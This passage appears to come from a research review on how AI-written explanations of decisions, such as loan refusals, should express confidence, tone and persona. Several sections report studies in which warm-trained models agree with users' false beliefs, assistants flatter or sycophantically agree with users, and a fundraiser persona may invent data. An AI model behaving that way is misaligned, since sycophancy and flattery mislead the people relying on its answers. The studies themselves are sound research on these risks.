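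| 20 right and 12 wrong (useful signal) | 70 | 12.4 | +2.4 points | 25.5 points |
| 20 wrong (perfect signal) | 76 | 10 | +6 points | 45 points |

Hedging everything or hedging at random does not change discrimination. Random hedges produce a smaller calibration gap than perfect ones because they happen to bring total acceptance closer to 80%. A bank that looked only at calibration could conclude that random hedges were better.

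The useful signal flags 60% of wrong decisions and 25% of right ones, which corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.74. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that models' confidence signals typically have AUCs of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Even so, in the example these hedges lead officers to reject six more right decisions and accept only 3.6 fewer wrong ones, because right decisions are much more common. If each wrong decision accepted costs $500 and each right one rejected costs $50, the hedges save $1,800 and cost $300. If the two costs are swapped, they save $180 and cost $3,000.

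Correcting a signal's average level doesn't make it better at finding errors. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1 gave its chosen pieces an average probability of 97%, although it was right only 53% of the time across the full set of recordings. Poelitz and colleagues rescaled the probabilities so that they also averaged 53%, and the AUC fell from 0.644 to 0.623. Rescaling can help a developer decide how often to hedge, but the system will still hedge on many correct choices and fail to hedge on many wrong ones.

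A signal can also fail on the cases that cause errors. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' uncertainty barely changed. The models tended to choose one look-alike almost as confidently as they had chosen the correct piece. Newer models had similar difficulties, and the uncertainty of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 separated their right placements from their wrong ones with AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.67.

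The phrase "This was a close decision" would have the same weakness if the model had scored most of the applicants the bank wrongly refused far below the cut-off. The explanations for those refusals would not include the phrase, and its absence would reassure officers about the cases they most need to examine.

### General warnings

A general warning is easy to add because it needs no signal of how certain the system is. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) studied whether fuller risk information works better than the short disclaimers AI products usually carry. They assigned 500 US adults to five groups. One group saw only the line "AI can make mistakes" below sample health conversations with a chatbot. The other four first read a series of risk cards, each with an example of a poor response. The cards described either general risks of language models or risks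 specific to health, with or without an explanation of how the models' workings cause them.

People who read the cards trusted AI less for health information (2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13). Health-specific cards lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining how the models work had no clear additional effect (p = 0.071).

The cards did not detectably change people's confidence in deciding when to use AI, which averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without (p = 0.23). Many participants commented that they should be cautious and verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. One participant said the unreliability of AI "seems to make it useless or require a structured way of using it".

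A warning can lower trust without improving calibration. It can help people who accept too many of a system's outputs, but it moves the acceptance rate of people who already accept too few even further below the system's accuracy. It also doesn't help either group decide which outputs to reject. In the table of hedged decisions, a warning would belong with the case where all 100 decisions are hedged.

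Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on right answers more than wrong ones, so the study cannot show whether the cards improved calibration. People rated their own confidence about when to use AI in a single question, and more confidence is not always better. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and felt surest about when to use them. The cards narrowed both differences, so some of the people who became less confident may have had good reason to. This analysis was exploratory, however. People who saw the cards also rated the importance of each risk shortly before the trust questions, which may have enlarged the drop in trust. Because every group saw at least a disclaimer or the cards, the study does not show the effect of "AI can make mistakes" by itself.

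General warnings can still help people choose which tasks to give a system. After participants read the cards, their preference shifted from AI towards ordinary web search for medical questions and help with impairments, but there was no detectable shift for emotional companionship or advice on healthy living. If a bank's model performs poorly for self-employed applicants, warning its officers gives them a reason to check those applicants' files more closely.

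### Numbers and phrases

Numerical confidence is more precise than a phrase, but its usefulness also depends on how accurate the underlying signal is. If the puzzle system had shown its raw probabilities, people would have seen an average confidence of 97% from a system that was right about half the time.

Accurate numbers may not improve decisions either. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more readily than low-confidence ones but made no better decisions, because they had difficulty with the same cases as the AI. Kim and colleagues add that people, including experts, often misread numerical uncertainty and tend to find phrases more intuitive.

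Small changes in phrasing can have a large effect on how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* measured how often people chose to do so for different opening phrases. The rate was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". Every figure is a multiple of four, so each probably comes from about 25 responses and the exact values are uncertain. Even so, a writer who treated "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" as synonyms could change readers' behaviour considerably.

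Some tools now choose the phrase automatically. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model an answer and a list of hedges suited to the target level of confidence, and asks it to adjust only the tone. Language models supplied the estimates of how confident each hedge sounds, so a bank using the method should check a few hedges with its own readers.

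Readers can also learn how reliable a system's expressions of confidence are. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people corrected for an AI's misleading confidence signals after repeated experience. A loan officer might learn to treat "72%" as 60%, but only with the kind of feedback that changed people's reliance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### Confidence in other languages

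A hedge that works in one language may not work in translation. Rathi and colleagues had GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models answer exam questions in five languages and include an expression of certainty in each answer. Of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers, 11% were wrong in English, 15% in German and Japanese, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin.

The models partly followed the habits of each language. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, such as "I think", while in Mandarin 80% were strong. More hedging might protect Japanese readers, so the researchers tested how people respond. They recruited 45 bilingual speakers each of French, German and Japanese and showed them difficult geography questions with the opening words of an AI's answer, half in English and half in the other language. For each question, participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer.

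| Language | Relied on strongly worded answers | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The same people relied on the AI more in Japanese than in English at every level of certainty, including when it hedged. When hedging is routine politeness in a language, a hedge gives readers less reason to doubt the answer. Japanese therefore had the highest combined risk, about 1.6 times that of English, even though the models hedged more in Japanese.

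The product is a rough estimate because it combines error rates from exam questions with reliance rates from geography questions, and assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones. It also covers only strongly worded answers, a minority of GPT-4o's Japanese responses. The models date from 2024, so current error rates may be lower, but the differences in how people read hedges are less likely to have changed. A bank that writes to customers in several languages should test "this was a close decision" separately in each one, because even an accurate translation could give readers a different idea of how close it was.

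## Choosing a tone: warm, conversational or neutral

A system usually keeps the same friendly tone whether its decision is right or wrong, so the tone, unlike a hedge, can't show readers which decisions to doubt. Tone may still change how readily people believe the system, though the results of three experiments from 2026 seem to differ on the direction. People believed false health claims more when a chatbot was more conversational, and they agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong quiz answers when it was warm. But when an assistant argued with experts about a flood barrier, warmth made it less persuasive.

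### False health claims from a conversational assistant

In *Chat but Verify*, Mengqi Liao and Sundar studied how much 477 people trusted an assistant that gave them misinformation. (A different Liao wrote with Sundar about warranted cues.) McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. Participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each submitted one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The assistant was either more or less conversational, and people who used the more conversational version found the false information more credible.

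The researchers' explanation is that a conversational style suppresses the "negative machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. In this account, people who would normally hold these limits against a machine stop doing so when it chats with them. In an earlier conference abstract on the same 477 people, Liao and Sundar credited a different rule of thumb, the "social presence heuristic", which people apply when a machine feels like a social partner. Both could contribute. The researchers randomly assigned the style but not which rule of thumb people applied, so the effect on trust is better established than either explanation.

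The experiment also varied the warnings and verification options participants had. Some had no way to verify the answer. Others saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, had to click a verification button before continuing, or could click one if they wished. Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button.

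That last finding may reflect self-selection, because people who choose to check an answer may already have doubted it. Suppose half of a group are sceptics who would rate the answer 3 out of 7, and the other half would rate it 5. If only the sceptics click, and clicking changes nobody's mind, the clickers will average 3 and the rest 5, while a similar group with no button would average 4. The button would appear to lower credibility even though it had no effect. Researchers can avoid this by comparing everyone who was offered the button with everyone who wasn't, regardless of who clicked. The required check is an even cleaner test, since both sceptical and trusting people have to use it.

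The check may also have worked so well because every answer was false. Anyone who looked for supporting evidence had good reason to lower their rating. In a bank whose model is usually right, most checks would confirm the decision, and officers might trust the model more as a result. With no true answers to test, the experiment also cannot show whether a conversational style makes true answers more credible, which would be a benefit.

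### A warm chatbot that was wrong half the time

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each person, the chatbot was right three times and wrong three times. One question asked which non-primate animals first showed that they could recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants. Participants could question the chatbot, search the web or consult another AI system, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

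The warm chatbot's opening answers were the neutral ones rewritten to begin with "Amazing question!", include emotional words and emojis, and end with an offer to explore the topic further. People rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. The neutral rating is also above the middle of the scale, so the experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a mildly warm one.

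The table gives odds ratios, where 2 means warmth doubled the odds of the outcome and 1 means it made no difference. The intervals are calculated from the paper's estimates and standard errors.

| Outcome | Odds ratio, warm against neutral | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | 2.05 | 1.08 to 3.92 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | 1.93 | 0.97 to 3.84 | 0.057 |
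| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | 1.60 | 0.94 to 2.72 | 0.077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | 0.75 | 0.42 to 1.35 | 0.347 |

Someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have a 58% chance with the warm one. The data are compatible with anything from 42% to 72%, so the effect could be very small or large.

In Yazan and colleagues' study, warmth increased agreement by almost the same factor whether the chatbot was right or wrong. They emphasise the increase when it was wrong, which was the only one of the two results with a p-value below 0.05. Data Colada warns against comparing two p-values in this way, and the paper's combined model includes no interaction between warmth and correctness. A simpler reading is that warmth made people more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them.

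If that is right, the harm depends on the system's accuracy and on the cost of each kind of mistake. In the earlier example, readers of plain wording accept 68 of 80 right decisions and 8 of 20 wrong ones. If a warm tone doubled the odds of accepting each decision, they would accept about 73.5 right ones and 11.4 wrong ones, an increase of 5.5 and 3.4. At $500 for each wrong decision accepted and $50 for each right one rejected, the warm tone would cost about $1,700 and save about $275.

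People agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers without becoming detectably less accurate, partly because each question had three wrong options. A participant who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one, so some of the extra agreement may have replaced one mistake with another. The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a real drop in accuracy.

The models also adjust for several ratings that participants gave after seeing the chatbot's answer, including how hard they thought the question was for the chatbot. Warmth could have influenced those ratings. If a cheerful manner made the chatbot seem more capable, and people agreed with it for that reason, the adjustment would remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

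Warmth did not detectably change whether people checked the answers. Checking was mostly a matter of habit, with 82 people opening non-AI websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who tended to consult other AI sources were more accurate, but the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of them than usual. The paper suggests such checks as a way to limit overreliance, but the difference in accuracy may again reflect self-selection, since people who use a second AI system may already be better at this kind of question.

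### A warm assistant that argued with experts

In the flood-barrier experiment described earlier, the assistant argued that experts had exaggerated the project's risks. Yazan and colleagues measured persuasion by how many points participants' confidence in the experts dropped on a 0-to-100 scale, and reliance by whether people who had approved the experts' budget then rejected it. The "tailored" versions drew on the participant's background.

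| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Switched from approval to rejection | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60.3% | 97.5 |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54.2% | 118.5 |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 57.5% | 97.6 |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56.4% | 118.8 |

After adjustment for differences between participants, warmth alone reduced persuasion by 7.7 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.3), and tailoring alone reduced it by 7.6. The warm, tailored assistant was only 3.6 points less persuasive than the neutral, untailored one, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Averaged over tailored and untailored versions, warmth had no detectable effect.

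Emojis or praise, rather than warmth itself, might explain the loss. The warm assistant used emojis, and Yazan and colleagues cite earlier research in which smiling emoticons made people seem less competent in formal settings without making them seem warmer. The assistant also opened by praising the participant's question, which may have looked like a sales technique from an assistant trying to persuade them. The greetings, praise and emojis always appeared together, so their effects cannot be separated. None of them alone is enough to cause the loss, since the warm, tailored assistant also used them and was about as persuasive as the neutral, untailored one.

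Length cannot explain the effect of warmth, because the warm answers were no longer than the neutral ones. It is a more plausible explanation for the effect of tailoring, which added about 21 words to each answer. These were references to the reader's background and analogies that had no bearing on the flood budget, and irrelevant material can weaken the impact of relevant material. But tailoring added the same number of words in both tones and reduced persuasion only in the neutral one. Readability is harder to rule out. Warmth and tailoring both made the text easier to read, and neither had a significant effect alone once the researchers adjusted for this. But because the wording itself had changed the readability, the adjustment cannot separate their effects.

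The researchers suggest that mentioning someone's hobbies seems natural from a warm assistant but out of place from a neutral one. That would explain the pattern, but they did not ask participants how natural the answers seemed.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each experiment measured. The health experiment measured how credible participants found the assistant's information, while the flood experiment measured how much confidence participants lost in the experts the assistant argued against. A participant could have liked the warm assistant and still thought the experts knew more about floods. Praise may also come across differently before an answer to a question than before an argument against people who have just been introduced as experts.

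The quiz and the flood experiment conflict less on behaviour than their main results make it seem. Of the people in the flood experiment who had first approved the budget, 57.0% of those with a warm assistant and 57.1% of those with a neutral one switched to rejecting it. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −12 to +11 percentage points. In the quiz, the rise in agreement with wrong answers could have been as small as a few points, so an increase of 5 or 10 points would fit both experiments.

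The three experiments also put participants in different situations, which affects where the results apply. An applicant reading a letter at home, with no other source to hand, is most like the participants in the health experiment. A loan officer with access to the file resembles the quiz participants, who could check whatever they liked but often didn't. The flood experiment is the best guide when a system disagrees with a human specialist whose view the reader already knows. None of the three experiments involved a binding decision about the participant, and the flood budget had no consequences for anyone.

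### Praise and agreement

A writer can delete flattery such as "Amazing question!" without changing any of the claims. Sycophancy changes the claims themselves, because the system tells people what they want to hear even when it is untrue. Praising an applicant's "careful budgeting" in a letter that then lists two missed payments would be partly flattery and partly sycophancy.

*Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) varied compliments and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. Compliments raised trust by making the assistant feel more like a social presence. Agreeing with the user's opinion raised trust when the assistant was otherwise neutral, apparently because the agreement then seemed authentic. Flattery can increase trust without making the system more accurate, although the flood experiment suggests that praise does not always make an assistant more persuasive.

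Agreement seems to influence people's conclusions more than friendly wording does. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic assistant more than a non-sycophantic one, by 6% to 8% for its performance and by 6% to 9% on moral grounds. Friendly phrases such as "I'm here for you" did not affect participants' judgements of social situations, but they could still affect how participants saw the assistant.

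These preferences put plain wording at a commercial disadvantage. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed their opinions with one of several versions of an assistant. Those who used an "objective" version rated it 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, while those who used the ordinary assistant rated it 4.26 and 4.41. The ordinary assistant was already rather sycophantic, so people may have rated it higher more because it agreed with them than because of its tone. A product team that chose on satisfaction alone would keep the sycophantic version and might believe it had only chosen a tone.

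### When a warmer model gives different answers

In most of the evidence so far, researchers tried to keep the content the same. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, studied how making the model itself warmer affects the content. They had GPT-4o make the replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then trained five language models further on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions with known answers.

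The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical exam questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average effect was 7.4 points, smaller than the 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract.

The loss grew when the researchers added personal details to the questions.

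| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one illustration, a user feels down and thinks the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the mistake, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. Most still did about as well on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem.

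To check whether any further training would have had this effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. This suggests that warmth caused the effect, although the warm and cold rewrites may have differed in other ways. The researchers compared only 50 of the 3,667 warm replies with the original replies. Models often changed the certainty of a text in tests by Belem and colleagues, so some of the training examples may have taught more than a friendly manner.

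Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three models on the original replies. Performance often fell at least as much as it did after training on warm rewrites. For instance, the Llama model's accuracy on common misconceptions dropped from 74% to 65% after either kind of training. They argue that the declines come mainly from a mismatch between the training conversations and the test questions.

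The reply weakens the case against warmth but does not settle it. The original conversations contain ChatGPT's responses, while the warm versions are rewrites, so the two sets may differ in quality as well as tone. If rewriting improved the responses, it could have hidden some of the harm from warmth. Mismatch alone also does not easily explain why the cold-trained models mostly kept their accuracy, since they learned from the same conversations as the warm ones.

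Shi and colleagues then trained models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. In one version of the examples every reply was warm, and in the other the tone varied by task, with direct replies for mathematics, for instance, and warm ones for emotional support. Uniform warmth now did little harm to factual accuracy, but it lowered all three models' scores on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it otherwise gives. Llama's score fell from 0.50 to 0.27 with uniform warmth and to 0.42 with the varied tone. Shi and colleagues accept that tone contributes to some losses, a milder position than their title suggests.

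A standing instruction to be warm can cause the same problem without any training. Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy than training did. Shi and colleagues found that one warm instruction cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on trivia from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised Llama's mathematics score from 39% to 65% but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%. These are small or older models, so the figures may not hold for current ones. The effects still vary enough to justify testing the exact combination of model, instruction and task.

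### Restyling an explanation or changing the model

When a bank restyles a finished letter, the model has already made the decision and recorded its reasons. If the rewrite turns "two missed payments" into "a small hiccup", a reviewer can catch the change by comparing the two texts and restore the original claim. Once the reviewer approves the letter, the bank can use the same wording for every applicant with those reasons.

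A warm model works differently because the tone is present while it writes the answer, and so can affect which reasons it mentions, how strongly it states them and whether it corrects the reader. Suppose an applicant writes, "I'm devastated. I think you refused me because of my age." Even if age played no part in the decision, a warm model might agree and apologise for the unfairness. There is no neutral original to check that reply against, and the next applicant will write something different.

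The two interventions therefore need different tests. For restyled letters, the bank needs the list of claims and a comparison of readers' responses. For a warm model, it also needs the error rate of the model's answers, measured with the warm instruction or training in place. The test should include questions from customers who are upset or mistaken about their case, since the warm models of Ibrahim and colleagues did worst in those conditions. If the bank measured only customers' trust, it could see trust rise and miss that the answers had got worse.

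Many products combine the two, and so did the quiz. Its opening answers were fixed rewrites, but GPT-4.1 answered follow-up questions live in the assigned style. Most participants did not chat much, so the live replies probably had little effect on the results. In a service where people ask a dozen follow-up questions about a refusal, most of what they read would come from the live model.

### What speaks for each tone

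A neutral tone is probably the best choice for explaining a serious decision. It gives a rewriting model fewer chances to soften a claim, and it avoids the extra agreement with wrong answers that warmth produced in the quiz. But people may like the system less, and a curt refusal can seem hostile. Neutral wording also doesn't prevent a system that is wrong from persuading people. In the flood experiment, the neutral, untailored assistant moved people further from the experts than any other version, and most of those who had approved the budget changed their minds after talking to it.

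The main reason to use a warm tone is its effect on the reader's feelings. Shi and colleagues found that warm instructions reliably improved scores for emotional support, which someone who has just lost a loan or a benefit may need. Warmth is easiest to justify when the decision is very likely to be right or mistakes are easy to reverse. The case for it is weakest in tools for officers who check the model for errors, because they don't need consoling and every extra wrong decision they accept defeats the purpose of the review.

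Unlike a letter, a conversational format lets people ask what a word means or what they could do next. But the health experiment suggests that people will also find its false answers more credible. A bank that wants the format can add a button next to each answer that opens the case record, and it should not expect a small warning icon to work as well. It could also require officers to open the record in a random sample of cases. That would catch some errors and show how checking affects officers who would not have chosen to check.

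There is little reason to use praise in any of these settings, because it can raise trust but carries no information about the decision. In experiments by Okoso and colleagues, humorous wording did worse than neutral, formal and authoritative wording, and a formal tone showed no clear advantage over a neutral one.

A letter can also mix tones. The bank could open with a brief apology, state the reasons in the approved neutral wording, and close with a friendly offer of help and clear instructions for requesting a review. None of these experiments tested such a letter. The bank could test it by sending volunteers past refusals, some known to be wrong, in either the mixed or the fully neutral version. If volunteers with the mixed letter challenged fewer of the wrong refusals, the mixed tone would be making applicants less likely to get mistakes corrected.

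## Choosing a persona

One version of the loan letter opens, "As your senior credit adviser, I have declined your application." Designers call this a persona, but they also use the word for three other choices, and the evidence differs for each.

| What designers may mean by a persona | Example for the loan refusal | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| A role label | "Senior credit adviser" | Who seems to be speaking |
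| A personality expressed in language | A cheerful, talkative letter, or a dry and careful one | The manner, in the same way for every reader |
| A style matched to the reader's personality | A lively letter for an outgoing applicant and a terse one for a reserved applicant | The manner, differently for each reader |
| Content tailored to the reader's circumstances | "With two children at school, another monthly payment would leave you little room." | How the reasons connect to the reader's life |

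A role label adds a claim about who made the decision or wrote the letter. A personality or a matched style doesn't have to add any claims, although a language model asked for one may change the content anyway. Tailoring almost always adds claims. The sentence about the two children may be true, but if the bank's model never used household size, the sentence gives the applicant a reason that didn't affect the refusal.

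Readers can also infer a role that nobody stated. Degachi and colleagues wrote the same health advice in a scientific and a friendly style and asked people which role suited the assistant. People chose "health expert" 28 of 42 times for the scientific style and 11 of 44 times for the friendly one. A bank that deletes "senior credit adviser" from a letter but keeps the technical vocabulary may still give the impression that an expert wrote it.

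Researchers have studied explicit role labels less. Degachi and colleagues describe an experiment by Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) in which people found a health chatbot less usable when it played a nursing student than when it played a nurse or a doctor. In another, by Nißen and colleagues (2022), younger people bonded more closely with expert-like agents and older people with peer-like ones. Usability and closeness are impressions of the agent, so neither result shows whether a role label helps people tell good advice from bad.

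### A personality expressed in language

*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) tested eight personalities on 360 people. Each person chatted for three minutes with GPT-4o, which played a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. The fundraiser was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, in every combination. Participants then decided how much of an imaginary €10 to donate and rated the fundraiser.

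| Change in personality | Rated trust | Rated competence | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic instead of optimistic | −0.22 points (p = 0.02) | −0.37 points (p < 0.001) | Slightly higher (p = 0.05) |
| Rational instead of emotional | No detectable effect | +0.36 points (p < 0.001) | No detectable effect |
| Authoritative instead of submissive | No detectable effect | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

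Donations did not differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = 0.07). The researchers emphasize the slightly larger donations to pessimistic fundraisers and suggest that people gave to relieve the bad mood caused by the chat. Pessimism did lower people's mood, but its effect on donations was small and borderline significant, and the researchers did not test whether the lower mood led people to give more.

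People who trusted the fundraiser more also gave more, by about €0.97 for each extra point of trust. But trust does not appear to explain how personality affected donations. If it did, the 0.22-point loss of trust should have cut donations to pessimistic fundraisers by about €0.21, but they rose instead. Participants also rated the fundraiser after deciding what to give, so some may have rated it highly because they had just given it money.

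The lack of an effect from authority is hard to interpret because many readers did not notice how authoritative the fundraiser was. In a separate check with 193 people, 89% recognised the intended optimism or pessimism and 74% the reasoning style, but only 59% recognised whether the fundraiser was authoritative or submissive. When it was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter identified it as submissive, apparently because they took its cheerfulness for confidence.

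Genç and colleagues did not isolate wording either. They instructed the pessimistic fundraiser never to mention hope and to concentrate on loss and death. Rational fundraisers used statistics, while emotional ones told personal stories, and all of them were allowed to make up realistic data. A pessimistic loan letter written to similar instructions might say that a later application is also likely to fail, and the bank would have to support that prediction.

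Readers of a donation request, like readers of an explained decision, have to judge whether a stranger's claims are believable. The tasks differ in most other ways, because the fundraiser openly wants something, no amount is the correct one to give, and there is no decision for the reader to check or contest. The results are a reason to expect that a gloomy manner will somewhat reduce trust in a system, but they provide very little evidence about whether an applicant would challenge a wrong refusal.

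Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) come closer to studying explanation in *The Differential Effects of Agreeableness and Extraversion on Older Adults' Perceptions*. They showed 140 older adults storyboards in which a home voice assistant gave a character reminders or emergency alerts and then explained why. Participants found an agreeable assistant more empathetic and a disagreeable one less likeable, but neither version detectably changed how intelligent they thought the assistant was. This fits the theory that people judge warmth and competence separately, but fits less well with the charity experiment, where pessimism lowered both trust and perceived competence, though the pessimistic fundraiser also made bleaker claims. The older adults were watching somebody else receive an explanation, so their ratings may not match those of people whose own applications were rejected.

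### Matching the style or tailoring the argument

Rahman and colleagues varied matched style and tailored content separately in their stock-ranking experiment, which makes it the best evidence available on the difference between the two. The 240 participants, all of whom had invested in shares before, filled in questionnaires about their personality, values and circumstances. GPT-5.4 then argued for a preassigned ranking of three drug companies, using matched style, tailored content, both or neither, with 60 participants in each group.

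In every group, the AI argued in the same six steps: it gave its ranking, justified its first choice, compared first with second, compared second with third, restated the ranking in terms of growth, finances and risk, and summed up. In groups with a matched style, it adjusted the length, punctuation, tone and hedging of its replies to the participant's personality, so an extraverted person got exclamation marks and perhaps emojis. In groups without a matched style, it wrote flat, plain statements. In groups with tailored content, it tied every reply to a fact about the participant's life, such as age, job, income or household. The AI presented about the same amount of the evidence to each group, according to language model ratings of the transcripts.

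Each row of the table compares the 120 people who received a treatment with the 120 who did not, first for style and then for content.

| Outcome | Flat style | Matched style | Untailored content | Tailored content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 40.8% | 53.3% | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Moved towards the AI's ranking (at most 4) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Trusted the AI to perform well (0–7) | 5.32 | 5.33 | 5.25 | 5.41 |
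| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.35 | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

Tailoring clearly made people more likely to change their rankings (the rough 95% interval for the increase is 12 to 36 percentage points), and it moved them closer to the AI's ranking. Their ratings of the AI's trustworthiness and correctness did not detectably change, but they noticed its influence. A bank testing a tailored letter would therefore learn more from a question about influence than from a trust questionnaire.

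It is unclear whether matched style affects how people rank. The share of people who changed their ranking was 12.5 points higher with matched style (p = 0.044), but p rose to 0.351 after the researchers corrected for the number of behaviours they had tested. A rough interval for the increase runs from about zero to 25 points, so the data are compatible with either a negligible effect or one as large as the tailoring effect. However, the extra changes did not bring people any closer to the AI's ranking, which makes it doubtful that the matched style persuaded anyone.

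Rahman and colleagues also ran equivalence tests on the ratings, to check whether the data ruled out differences larger than 0.4 standard deviations, or about 0.55 points on the trust scale. All eight ratings passed for matched style, so matching probably changed trust by less than about half a point in either direction. Six ratings passed for tailored content. The exceptions were felt influence, which rose, and likeability, which fell from 4.19 to 4.00 out of 5. The likeability result was too uncertain to establish whether tailoring had an effect.

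These equivalence tests give designers only partial guidance. The researchers chose the equivalence limit after collecting the data, as they acknowledge. They also ran the tests only on ratings and not on rankings, the outcome a bank would care about most.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the match itself matters, because people with a matched style heard an AI with a personality, while the others heard one with hardly any. To isolate the effect of the match, an experiment would have to give some people a style suited to somebody else. Mathur and colleagues found that highly agreeable participants were especially critical of the disagreeable assistant, which hints at what such an experiment might find. A system might therefore lose more by guessing a reader's personality wrongly than it would gain by guessing correctly.

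People noticed the tailored content much more than the matched style. Tailored content raised their answers by 2.18 points on a 7-point question about whether the AI had tailored its recommendations to them. A matched style raised answers to the equivalent question about communication style by only 0.51 points. A bolder style might have had a larger effect.

By contrast, tailoring made a neutral assistant less persuasive in the flood-barrier experiment by Yazan and colleagues. The most likely reason for the difference is that age and income, unlike the personal references in that experiment, bear on the decision. Nobody has tested that explanation directly. If it is right, tailoring will have the most effect in the decisions that banks, insurers and benefit offices make, since these depend on the reader's circumstances.

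Less experienced investors may need more protection. They reported feeling more influenced by the AI than experienced investors did (5.14 versus 4.29). They also tended to move further towards its ranking, though this difference was not significant after correction. This analysis was exploratory, and expertise did not detectably change how well tailoring worked.

### Whether a persona gets people to check sources

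Degachi and colleagues hoped a persona could make people check what they read. They gave 57 people a scripted, three-part conversation about coffee and heart health. One persona was scientific, with statistics and medical terms, and the other was friendly, with jokes and emojis. One of the three answers always contained an error, and each answer came with two links to pages with the correct information.

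The researchers describe the facts in the two scripts as the same, but the friendly script contains at least one extra claim. The scientific assistant says that filtered coffee is "less atherogenic" than boiled coffee, while the friendly one says that it is less likely to upset cholesterol levels and adds that "it's tastier too!"

Of the 57 people, 38 opened no links. People loaded the source pages more often with the friendly persona (p = 0.007), but the persona alone did not predict how many different links they opened.

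That p-value is weak evidence. Four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each, while the typical participant loaded none. The analysis used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a count is about equal to its mean. Here the mean was 3.6 and the variance about 58, and a gap that large makes the model's p-values too small. The model also estimated 18 quantities from only 57 people. A higher count may not mean more checking, because someone who switches between the chat and one article adds to the count each time the page loads.

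The persona's effect appeared to depend on health literacy, the ability to find, understand and use health information. People with high health literacy opened more links with the friendly persona, while people with low health literacy opened more with the scientific one. Perceived risk also varied.

| Health literacy | Perceived risk, friendly persona | Perceived risk, scientific persona |
|---|---|---|
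| Low | 8.14 | 9.10 |
| Medium | 9.17 | 7.67 |
| High | 7.80 | 7.00 |

The scale has a neutral point of 9. People with low literacy may have found the scientific text hard to follow, regarded it as riskier, and looked at the sources for help. Some participants did say that they had trouble understanding it. But judging from the averages, the six groups in the table probably had only 6 to 12 members each, and two or three unusual people could shift the average of such a small group by one point. The pattern is worth testing again, but a bank should not yet choose a persona because of it.

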